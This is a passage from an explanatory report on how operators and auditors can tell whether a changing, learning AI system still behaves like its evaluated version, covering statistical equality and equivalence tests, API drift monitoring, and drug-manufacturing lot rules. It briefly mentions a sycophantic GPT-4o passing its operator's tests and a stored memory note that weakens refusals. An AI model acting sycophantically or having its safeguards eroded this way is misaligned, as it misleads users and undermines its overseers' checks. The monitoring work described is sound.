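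The difference is usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then depends on that changed token. This is more likely to happen in a long answer. At a hypothetical rate of one changed token in a thousand, with each token independent of the rest, two runs of a 500-token answer would match throughout only about 61% of the time ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). Microsoft's *Reproducible output* also warns that, for the OpenAI models the company hosts, requests that allow longer outputs are generally less deterministic, even with a fixed seed.

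Anthropic's compiler fault was an extreme version of this problem. It depended on the batch size and on which operations ran before and after it, and could change when engineers switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. A manifest could have identified the exact compiler and sampling code without showing that they sometimes discarded the best token.

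An operator could record the hardware and the batching rules, and could force the software to add numbers in a fixed order, though this would slow it somewhat. But few operators can record the exact mix of traffic at the time of each answer. A manifest therefore identifies something closer to a distribution of answers than a single answer, and one changed reply is weak evidence that the system has changed. Evaluators have to compare many outputs from two states to find out whether they behave alike.

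## Testing whether two states of a system behave alike

When the top hash of the shop's refund assistant changes, the operator has to decide how similarly the old and new states must behave for the old evaluation to still apply.

### Three standards of sameness

The easiest standard to check is identical bytes, since the operator only has to compare two manifests. A more relevant standard is identical output distributions, which requires the old state $z$ and the new state $z'$ to give each possible answer with the same probability for every input $x$, or $p(\cdot \mid z, x) = p(\cdot \mid z', x)$. The most practical standard is equivalence within limits. The operator picks properties that matter, such as accuracy at arithmetic or the refusal rate on requests for malware, decides in advance how much each may change, and shows that the new state stays within those limits.

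| Change | Identical bytes? | Same output distribution? | Equivalent within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy of the weights | No | No, though most differences are small | Often, for benchmark accuracy |
| A new document in the retrieval store | No | Only for questions that don't retrieve it | Yes for general traits, no for the facts in the document |
| A changed refusal rate on one rare topic | No, if the manifest covers whatever changed | No, but ordinary samples seldom reveal it | No, if the operator chose to test that topic |

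Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They commonly call the result nearly lossless because its benchmark score barely changes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared compressed models with their originals, question by question, in 1,707 published pairs of test results. The two scores were equal in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right, which left the score unchanged.

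The new policy document poses a different problem because the shop wants its assistant's answers about refunds to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's general traits from its tools, its permissions and stored facts such as a customer's billing record. The assistant could pass a test of honesty and refusals even if the new document contained a serious error, so the shop also needs to test its answers about refunds.

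Changes in behavior on rare topics are even harder to detect. Suppose an update makes the system much more willing to explain how to culture a particular pathogen, and one request in 10,000 concerns that pathogen. Averages over ordinary traffic will not change noticeably. To detect the change, an evaluator has to think of the topic beforehand and write prompts about it.

### Model Equality Testing, step by step

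In a two-sample test, a statistician draws samples from two sources and works out how surprising their differences would be if the sources were identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this to companies that host open models such as Meta's Llama. An auditor can download the weights Meta released and run them as a reference, but gets only text from the hosting company. The test works as follows:

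1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten completions per prompt from the reference and as many from the API, or 250 from each, with up to 50 tokens in each completion.
3. For every pair of completions of the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count $k$.
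4. The program averages $k$ within the reference sample, within the API sample and between the two, and combines the averages into one statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{API, API}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref, API}}.$$

5. The program shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

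Suppose the reference completes a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API completes it with "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two completions from each source match in two positions. The four pairs that take one completion from each source match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The statistic is $2 + 2 - 2(1.5) = 1$. If both sources drew from the same distribution, the statistic would average zero over repeated samples.

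With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, meaning it detected a real change about three times in four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new data) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the new data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a narrow update can have detectable effects elsewhere.

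Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

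Because the statistic compares tokens position by position, it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. For example, a system that names a substance and rates it might reply "aspirin safe" half the time and "cyanide deadly" the other half. An altered system might instead reply "aspirin deadly" half the time and "cyanide safe" the other half. Each word is as common in each position as before, so the statistic averages zero however many samples the auditor takes.

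It is also weak against a change that affects few requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an API that sends a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests to a substitute model, so that customers receive

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R,$$

where $P$ is the advertised model's distribution and $R$ the substitute's. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to $\epsilon^2$ of its full value. When Anthropic's router first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, an auditor whose requests were misrouted at that average rate would have been looking for a signal about one 16,000th as large as that of a complete replacement.

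### Watching hosted models for changes

An early study of drift in hosted language models, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, according to *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026). The GardenBench team now runs about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models every day for under $50. In their trial run in late July 2026, the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to worsen within days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced changes to the model. Those changes may explain the dip, but in August the scores of the top three models varied so much from day to day that they kept swapping places, so a brief dip is weak evidence by itself.

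More sensitive methods use the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these values. The values fluctuate with server load, so the researchers compared averages over many requests, using a shuffling test like the one above. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Adapter training was harder to detect, since one step changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. This difficulty matters for services that train an adapter for each customer.

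The team then checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. It had no independent record to check these suspected changes against. It had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply. Hourly monitoring with its method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities the team's method needs.

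A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the best continuation. If an update opens a gap of $\delta$ between their scores, the leading token's probability at temperature $T$, ignoring all other tokens, becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

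Suppose a model's two most likely tokens are tied, and a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At a temperature of 1, the model now picks the higher-scoring token 50.2% of the time, a change nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it picks that token 99.995% of the time. A prompt that used to produce two different answers now produces only one, which a few requests can reveal. To find such prompts, the researchers sent many very short ones three times each at temperature zero and kept those that gave more than one answer.

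They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these was a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The others may have been updates to weights, software or hardware, since the method detects all three but doesn't distinguish between them.

High sensitivity can be a drawback for an evaluator, because a test may flag a harmless compiler update just as it flags a weakened refusal. *API-TAIL* (2026) similarly argues that audits comparing an API with a single reference deployment confuse legitimate choices about how to serve a model with the substitution of another model. It therefore calibrates the test so that it wrongly flags any honest provider at most 10% of the time.

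Outsiders also lack a confirmed baseline for comparison. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers and found that none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. Monitoring from release day could show that a model had not changed since then, but not that it was the model described in those documents. Six of the nine providers also restricted benchmarking or competitive uses in their terms of service, which may discourage independent tests.

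### Measuring distance from a reference version

An operator that runs its own model has the full probabilities and can use them to measure how far each update moves the model from the reference version, the fixed and fully evaluated state. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros tried this in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (June 2026). They trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on one task after another, using a single adapter that carried over between tasks. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems, with 500 training examples for each.

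After each task they ran the model on a fixed reference set of prompts that it never trained on. They compared its next-token probabilities $p_k$ with those of the original model, $p_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p_k(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_k(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

This measure is zero if the distributions are identical and becomes large when the updated model gives high probability to tokens that were very unlikely before. Arithmetic training caused the largest jump in all three models, whether it came first or last. When it came last, it also lowered accuracy on arithmetic itself.

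Across 18 checkpoints, models that had diverged further tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. But the correlation was −0.85 when arithmetic training came last and only −0.29 when it came first, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a sample of nine. The results for individual models make a single threshold look even less workable. In the original order, arithmetic training raised the divergence of Alibaba's Qwen model from 0.37 to 3.27, while its average accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. Science training raised the divergence of Google's Gemma model only from 3.02 to 3.68, but its accuracy fell from 52% to 44%. Paula and colleagues therefore consider the measure useful for diagnosis but not yet ready to be used for deciding when an operator should intervene.

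### Why finding no difference proves little

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models. It warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples taken. A more basic problem is that a difference test assumes the two states are the same and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence, so an operator who collects very little evidence will almost always pass.

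Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain class of prompts, a rate already known from extensive testing, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The corresponding cut-offs on the normal curve are 1.645 and 0.84, and the number of prompts it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.84\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{0.02 - 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 800.$$

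The operator would expect 8 harmful answers at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and could raise the alarm at 13. If it also had to estimate the old rate by testing the old state, it would need about 1,830 prompts for each state. With 100 prompts, it would usually see one or two harmful answers at either rate.

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give some in use. If the true rate of harmful answers is $q$, the chance of seeing none in 800 prompts is $(1-q)^{800}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 0.37%. The same arithmetic applies to the detectors. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls. With only 16 controls, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

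### Equivalence tests and margins

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the operator declares a margin, $m$, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. It then assumes that the states differ by at least $m$ and tries to refute this with two one-sided tests, one for a rise and one for a fall. In practice, the operator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

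Suppose the old state refuses 90% of the test prompts on a dangerous topic and the new state refuses 88%, and the operator has declared a margin of 5 percentage points. The conclusion depends on the number of prompts:

| Prompts per state | 90% interval for the change, in points | Difference detected? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.3 to +5.3 | No | No |
| 800 | −4.6 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
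| 10,000 | −2.7 to −1.3 | Yes | Yes |

The operator learns little from 100 prompts and should not report that refusals are unchanged. With 10,000, it can be confident both that refusals fell and that the drop was smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed statistically significant gaps, but all were under 5 points, well inside a preset margin of 10.

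The operator can save a lot of testing by giving both states the same prompts. The number required then depends on $p_d$, the proportion of prompts on which one state succeeds and the other fails. If the states are truly equal on average, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.28}{m}\right)^2 p_d.$$

Singh gives the example of two compressed copies of one model that disagreed on 17.66% of mathematics problems, although their scores were only 0.58 points apart. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives a sample size of about 3,780 problems, and the evaluation used 1,000. Singh's figure is lower, 2,730, because it uses 0.84 where this formula uses 1.28. The value 0.84 is right for a test in one direction, but here the estimated difference can be too large in either direction, and with 2,730 problems two equal models would pass only about 60% of the time.

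Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, so testing for rare harms with a small margin takes a very large number of prompts. Suppose the rate of harmful answers was known to be 1% and has not changed. The operator needs about 1,000 prompts to show that the rate has risen by less than one percentage point, and about 65,000 to show that it has risen by less than a tenth of a point.

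The margin also has to be set before the test. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin calculated afterwards is weaker because it shows only which effects the data rule out, not whether an effect of that size would matter. Setting the margin requires a judgement about how much harm or inconvenience is acceptable, which statistics can't supply. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for a refusal rate near 90% but would be far too wide for a harmful-answer rate of 1%. Even differences within the margin can add up over a series of updates.

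Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that can run continuously and allows for a set amount of difference between the states. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on whether scores, such as those for toxicity, will differ between the old and new states. The payouts are set so that its expected profit is never above zero while the difference stays within the tolerance. If its money grows twentyfold, the auditor raises an alarm. This threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. In their experiments the test detected changes in behaviour within hundreds of prompts. But the test assumes that the states are within tolerance until the evidence shows otherwise, so the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that they are equivalent.

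All of these calculations assume that the scoring stays the same. Singh found that changing the software that extracts final answers from a model's output raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 23% to 57%, even though the output was identical. Many evaluators now use another language model to grade answers, and that model may change too. An operator should therefore record the grader and its settings as carefully as the system it grades, and regrade the old answers whenever the grader changes.

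### Checking mechanisms instead of answers

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes an alternative to this sampling. If researchers knew which parts of a model produce refusals, an operator could check after each update that those parts still work. Checking 50 internal features might take much less work than sampling from an almost unlimited range of prompts. It might also give earlier warning, since a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model began to fail behavioural tests.

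Barez concedes that the tools don't exist yet. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mostly describes one fixed set of weights. In some open models, researchers can find patterns of internal activity that strongly influence refusals, and they could measure these patterns again after an update. But if a pattern disappears, refusal may have weakened, or training may have moved the pattern elsewhere in the network. A pattern that survives may no longer affect the answers in the same way. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to go back to testing the model's answers.

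General measures of internal change are easier to calculate but hard to interpret, because a larger change does not always mean worse performance. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tracked a Qwen model through seven rounds of training, measuring how far its internal representations moved and how well it predicted reference texts. With one training method, the representations of mathematics moved by 97% and those of code by 39%. Yet the model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while its error on code rose by 40%.

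Checking the weights would also miss changes elsewhere in the deployed state. The stored note about a penetration tester, for example, makes an assistant less likely to refuse but leaves every refusal mechanism in place. To catch this, the operator would have to examine the model's internal activity with the note in its context window, and repeat that for each user's memory. Customers of closed models can't examine that activity.

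## Dividing a continuous process into lots

A system that learns in use may pass through hundreds of states in a month, and no operator has the resources to evaluate all of them fully. Drug makers can't test every tablet either, partly because many of the tests destroy the tablet. They divide their output into lots, test a sample from each, and release or reject each lot as a whole.

### Batches and lots in drug law

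*§ 210.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines "batch" and "lot" for drug manufacturers. A batch is a specific quantity that the manufacturer makes under a single order, in one cycle of manufacture, and intends to be uniform "within specified limits". A lot is a batch or an identified portion of one. A continuous process may have no natural cycle, so a lot made that way is "a specific identified amount produced in a unit of time or quantity". The manufacturer can choose where each lot begins and ends, but it must make the drug in a way that assures uniformity within each lot.

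The rule treats a lot as uniform even though its tablets differ slightly in weight and drug content, as long as they stay within the limits. A lot number is any combination of characters from which someone can determine the complete history of the lot's manufacture, storage and distribution. The name "GPT-4o" would not have qualified in April 2025, because it covered several different states of the model that month.

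Other US rules draw the boundary differently. For bottled drinks whose containers have no common code, the default lot is a day's production, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.165.3 Definitions*. In its 1998 wording, reproduced in Docket Alarm's *Exhibit 1035 21 CFR 600 3 1998* (1998), the rule for biological products such as vaccines required the maker to have mixed the material thoroughly in a single vessel, which gives a physical reason to expect uniformity. Under the medical device rule in CustomsMobile's *§ 820.3*, a lot can consist of devices that share a software version. This rule is the closest to the AI case, but it assumes that a software version is fixed.

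### How manufacturers set the size of a lot

Regulators and drug companies write common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guide to making active ingredients, Q7, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also publishes, treats "batch" and "lot" as synonyms and lets a batch be a defined fraction of continuous production. A later guideline, Q13, which the ICH adopted in November 2022, deals specifically with continuous manufacturing. It applies in Europe as *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023), published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The FDA's version, *Q13 Continuous Manufacturing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2023), is non-binding advice.

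A manufacturer can set the size of a batch under Q13 in three main ways:

- by the quantity of output material;
- by the quantity of input material;
- by run time at a defined mass flow rate.

A manufacturer can use another method if it has a scientific justification. The FDA's 2019 draft guidance, quoted in *Quality Considerations for Continuous Manufacturing Draft Guidance for Industry* (2022), also listed "production variation", such as a switch to a new lot of raw material.

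The batch size may be a range. In one of the tablet examples in Q13, the company needs batches of 360 to 1,080 kg to meet demand, and it sets the size by run time. At a hypothetical 30 kg an hour, a batch would take 12 to 36 hours. The company has to justify the range to the regulator. After approval, it can vary the size within the range under its own quality system, but to go outside the range it needs supporting data and must either notify the regulator or get prior approval.

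Whatever the range, the company must fix the intended size of each batch before production starts. Otherwise it could wait for the results and then choose boundaries that favor it, either by separating a bad hour into its own tiny batch or by extending the batch until the bad hour no longer showed in the average.

The company also needs a numerical measure of consistency between batches, with acceptable limits. When a batch is defined by the amount collected, one such measure is the ratio of diverted material to collected material. Suppose a company collects 500 kg for every batch, but diverts 10 kg during one and 150 kg during the next. Both batches may be fine, but the line ran worse during the second, which no one could tell from the batch sizes alone.

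### Control without a steady state

Uniformity depends on the process staying in a state of control while it makes the lot. This is a weaker condition than a steady state, which the glossary of Q13 defines as "a stable condition that does not change over time". A process in a state of control may keep changing, as long as the quantities the company monitors stay within set ranges. If the acceptable proportion of drug in a blend is 9.5% to 10.5%, a line whose blend keeps varying between 9.8% and 10.2% is in a state of control but not in a steady state.

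Staying within the range is not sufficient, however. A proportion that climbs slowly from 9.8% to 10.4% has not yet broken a limit, but it soon may. The company must have a way to detect such a drift and should find the cause, for example variable ingredients or worn equipment. It should also average its measurements over suitable intervals instead of over the whole run. The same precaution matters for AI. If a system gives wrong refund advice in 4% of answers for two hours and in 0.5% for the other 46 hours of a lot, the average is

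$$\frac{2 \times 4\% + 46 \times 0.5\%}{48} \approx 0.65\%,$$

which would pass a limit of 1%, even though the two bad hours exceeded it fourfold.

Industry objected to parts of the draft, including the term "steady state", after the EMA released it in July 2021 as *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2021). According to Eglovitch's *Pharmaceutical groups want more clarity on continuous manufacturing guideline* (2021), a trade group for makers of inactive ingredients said that people often find the term confusing. The European drug companies' federation, EFPIA, pointed out in the EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2022) that, strictly speaking, no process ever completely reaches a steady state. The ICH kept the term but changed the description of control from quantities that "are within" their ranges to quantities that "are changing within"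 them.

The draft had also expected companies to notice values inside the specified range but outside the historical one. The ICH removed this expectation after EFPIA argued that continuous monitoring made the comparison unnecessary and that companies might read it as a new requirement. BioPhorum, a collaboration of biotechnology manufacturers, asked for a duty to find out whether drift comes from the inputs or from ageing equipment, and the ICH added a very similar one. *ICH adopts Q13 guideline on continuous manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2022) describes the new text on drift as a concession to industry's requests for clarity, though the text adds to what manufacturers must do.

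EFPIA wanted the main text to confirm that a lot can be part of a run that lasts several weeks, so that a company could release and package early lots while the line was still running. The ICH didn't add this, perhaps because the definition in Q7 already permits it. The Biotechnology Industry Organization said that size might not be the most relevant basis for a batch when yields and flow rates vary, but the ICH left the three options unchanged.

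The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) criticised the consistency measure most sharply, arguing that comparing diverted with collected material would penalise cautious companies, which divert more than they have to. ISPE asked for the measure to become optional and for companies to manage it within their own quality systems. Only the second request succeeded. ISPE later wrote that many of its comments had entered the final text.

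Dahlgren and Hausner (2023), in *ICH Q13 and What Is Next for Continuous Manufacturing*, note that Q13 focuses on what a manufacturer must achieve and leaves each company to decide how. They think this can delay adoption, since some companies want more exact instructions. But this approach also makes the ideas easier to apply in other industries.

### Three ways to bound a lot of AI states

For an AI system, a lot is a set of successive deployed states that the operator releases or rejects together. Each of the ICH's three options has a fairly natural counterpart.

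| Drug manufacturer's boundary | AI counterpart | What it limits directly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of input | Feedback consumed by updates | How much new material can influence the system | A few items with a large effect |
| Quantity of output | Requests served | How many answers one lot can affect | A large change during quiet hours |
| Run time at a defined flow rate | Time, with a cap on the rate of change | How far the system can drift | Changes in behaviour that nobody measures |

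An operator that defines each lot by the amount of feedback might close it after updates have used a million ratings or accepted suggestions. This gives investigators a finite list of inputs to search if the system goes wrong. But the effect of feedback varies much more from one item to the next than the effect of a powder does from one kilogram to the next. A thousand approvals of routine edits may change almost nothing, while one planted document in a retrieval store can reverse the answer to a question. The operator therefore needs separate counts for the weights and the store.

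A limit on requests is the easiest to explain to a regulator or an insurer, because it caps the number of answers that one lot can affect. But it doesn't limit how much the system changes within a lot, since a company may install several updates overnight while serving few requests.

A drug lot can be measured by time only because the flow rate is fixed. Two hours at 30 kg an hour always makes 60 kg. For a learning system, a day doesn't correspond to a set amount of change unless the operator also limits how fast behaviour may change. If each update changes the probability of a harmful answer by at most $\epsilon$, then $n$ updates change it by at most $n\epsilon$. With an update every five hours, as in Cursor's published cycle, a 25-hour lot contains five updates. If the cap is 0.1 percentage points per update, the probability can change by at most 0.5 percentage points over the lot.

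It is hard to guarantee such a cap. An operator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the KL divergence between successive states, but divergences don't simply add up from one update to the next. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts them into something that does. For any set of answers $A$, such as all the harmful ones,

$$\big|\,p_k(A \mid x) - p_{k-1}(A \mid x)\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, p_{k-1})}.$$

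If the divergence for whole answers is at most 0.0002, each update changes the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt by at most 1 percentage point, and five updates change it by at most 5 points. For a 500-token answer, however, that cap averages only 0.0000004 per token, which permits very little learning. Some of the divergences Paula and colleagues measured were above 3, where the bound exceeds 100% and so excludes nothing. Actual changes are usually much smaller than the bound allows, so an operator would probably set the cap by experiment and also test the system's behaviour at the end of each lot.

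These limits work best together. The operator could close a lot after 24 hours, a million pieces of feedback or 300,000 requests, whichever comes first. The FDA draft's "production variation" suggests a large deliberate change as another trigger. Replacing the base model should end a lot immediately, just as a drug manufacturer might start a new lot with a new supply of raw material.

The operator could measure consistency by tracking the share of proposed updates it rejects. ISPE's criticism applies here too, since an operator that refuses every doubtful update will look worse than a careless one. The rejection rate is therefore more useful for comparing an operator with its own past than with other operators. An operator that normally rejects one update in twenty and suddenly rejects six in twenty has reason to investigate its feedback, even if every update it released passed.

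### The parts of an accountable version

A lot identifies only which states belong together. An accountable version is a lot with enough information attached for an outsider to find out what the system was, what the operator promised about it and who decided to release it. The term is a proposal with no legal standing, and it combines the drug rules with the manifests and margins described earlier. Several of its parts have precedents in AI. Barez, for example, has called for logs of what a system learned and limits on drift.

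Before a lot opens, the operator declares its boundaries by amount of feedback, number of requests or length of time. As in medicine manufacturing, this prevents the operator from redrawing the boundaries after an incident.

A *manifest* lists the top hash of every shared state in the lot and when each state began and ended. It corresponds to the lot number and, like the lot number, must be backed by retained material. A hash can only be matched to a file that someone still has, so if the operator deletes the old prompts and checkpoints, the manifest will show that something changed, but nobody will be able to examine what. The operator must therefore keep the files for as long as complaints may arrive.

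*A reference version.* Q7 distinguishes primary from secondary reference standards for laboratory tests. Laboratories establish that a primary standard is authentic through extensive analysis. They approve a secondary standard by comparing it with the primary one, then use it for routine work. The AI equivalent of a primary standard is the fully evaluated state, which serves as the reference version. To save time, an operator may compare each update with the previous checkpoint, but it must also compare each lot with the reference version to catch a gradual decline.

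The *stated limits of change* are the margins within which every state in the lot should behave like the reference version. For the shop's assistant, they might be 2 points for the accuracy of refund advice and half a point for the rate at which it reveals other customers' data. The limits cover only what somebody thought to measure. If OpenAI had defined an accountable version using its own tests, the sycophantic GPT-4o would still have passed, but outsiders could have seen that no limit covered sycophancy.

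The ICH dropped the comparison with historical ranges, but AI operators also have more reason than drug companies to keep it. Chemists often know how much of an impurity is dangerous, but nobody knows as well how far a refusal rate can fall before people get hurt. A value that is within the permitted limits but outside the historical range therefore deserves attention.

*A release record* contains the test results, the grader's version, any exceptions and the decision itself. The American rule for PET drugs, the short-lived radioactive tracers that hospitals use in scans, defines "final release" in the eCFR as the authoritative decision by a responsible person to permit the use of a batch in humans. It also allows a conditional release, which the facility makes before it has completed a required test because the analytical equipment has malfunctioned. AI operators will need a similar category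 for releasing an urgent security fix while the grading model is down. The record should then show which test is missing.

An accountable version needs a named responsible party. US drug rules require a quality control unit, which may be a single person, and Q7 adds that it must be independent of production. Similarly, an AI company's team whose bonus depends on how often users accept suggestions should not be the only one to approve an update that increases acceptance. When a product is built on a rented model, the model provider can answer for the weights and serving software, and the shop for its prompt, documents and tools. Someone must also answer for the combination, since parts that pass their own tests may still fail when used together. The shop is the obvious candidate because only it can test the whole product.

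### One day in a learning assistant

Imagine an assistant that retrains on live feedback. On one day, its operator puts new checkpoints into service at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hours. It refreshes the retrieval index at hour 2 and edits the system prompt at hour 13. The name on the screen stays the same all day. The manifest would contain seven shared states:

| Hours | Checkpoint | Index | Prompt | What started the interval |
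|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | W1 | I1 | P1 | New checkpoint |
| 2–5 | W1 | **I2** | P1 | Index refresh |
| 5–10 | **W2** | I2 | P1 | New checkpoint |
| 10–13 | **W3** | I2 | P1 | New checkpoint |
| 13–15 | W3 | I2 | **P2** | Prompt edit |
| 15–20 | **W4** | I2 | P2 | New checkpoint |
| 20–24 | **W5** | I2 | P2 | New checkpoint |

Suppose the operator tests each new checkpoint before release, using the index and prompt it will run with. These tests cover five of the seven states but miss W1 with the new index and W3 with the new prompt, which together serve users for five hours of the day. At 10,000 requests an hour, users receive 50,000 answers from untested states, even though the operator could truthfully report that it had tested every checkpoint.

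The operator could test the index refresh and the prompt edit as separate updates, or hold them until the next checkpoints, at hours 5 and 15. Holding them would reduce the seven states to five and leave none untested, but the outdated index would stay in use for three more hours. An urgent correction couldn't wait for the next checkpoint.

If the operator has chosen 24-hour lots, all seven states belong to one lot, and all seven have to stay within the limits. In the tablet example in Q13, the manufacturer gives each predefined segment of a batch a unique code so that it can tell conforming from nonconforming material inside the batch. The seven top hashes can serve the same purpose. If the prompt edit turns out to be faulty, the operator can see that the fault affected the last 11 hours and leave the first 13 alone.

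In practice, the boundaries will be less clean than in the table, because a large service rarely switches all its servers at once. For some minutes, the old and new checkpoints both answer requests. The request log should record the top hash for each answer, since the time alone won't always identify the state.

### Shared states and private memories

Now give the assistant 50,000 users, each with a private memory that the system writes and reads. Each user's full state at time $t$ has two parts,

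$$z_u(t) = \big(s(t),\, m_u(t)\big),$$

where $s(t)$ is the shared part from the table and $m_u(t)$ is user $u$'s memory. If every memory changes twice during the day, at moments when the shared part doesn't, each user passes through nine states. The day contains 450,000 of them. Testing each with 800 prompts would take 360 million requests, which is 1,500 times the day's real traffic of 240,000. In fact there are more states than requests, so most likely about half of them never answer anyone.

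An operator can't list and test all these states beforehand. What it can do is fix the shared part exactly and restrict the private part to a permitted set $M$. With $f$ for some measured behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a set of dangerous prompts, the promise becomes

$$\big|\,f(s, m) - f(s_0, m_0)\,\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } m \in M.$$

$S$ is the set of seven shared states, $s_0$ is the reference version, $m_0$ is an empty memory and $\delta$ is the margin. A user whose memory is outside $M$ is outside the lot, and the operator could serve that user without memory until the problem is resolved.

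Software must be able to enforce the limits on $M$. For example, a memory might hold at most 2,000 tokens and expire after 90 days. It might record preferences and projects but no instructions about safety rules, and it should never give the system new permissions. The note that a user is a professional penetration tester is harder to handle. The operator can forbid such notes, which makes the assistant less helpful to real penetration testers, or permit them and include them in its tests. If those tests show that refusals fall by more than $\delta$, the operator has to widen the margin openly or change the system.

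Even good rules for single entries won't catch notes that are harmless alone but harmful in combination, so the operator also needs to test real memories. The US drug rules call for representative samples, drawn by a rational method such as random selection. If 300 randomly chosen memories all stay within the limits, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of users, or 500 people, have a memory that breaks them. To be equally confident that fewer than five people do, it would have to test about 22,500 memories, nearly half the total. Both figures assume that the tests classify each memory correctly, which is optimistic. Because memories are private, the operator might run the tests automatically without letting employees read the contents, or ask users for consent, though people who consent may not be typical.

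Random sampling is least effective against rare, deliberately constructed memories, so the operator also needs red-teaming, in which testers try to write the worst memory the rules allow.

### Are personalised systems uniform enough?

A critic could argue that this stretches the idea of a lot too far. A lot is supposed to be uniform, and under the old biologics rule a manufacturer could expect that because the material had been through one vessel. A laboratory that tests one vial learns about the others because they came from the same mixture. Private memories never mix, so testing Anna's assistant gives little information about Ben's, and calling both part of "version 41" may reassure Ben without protecting him.

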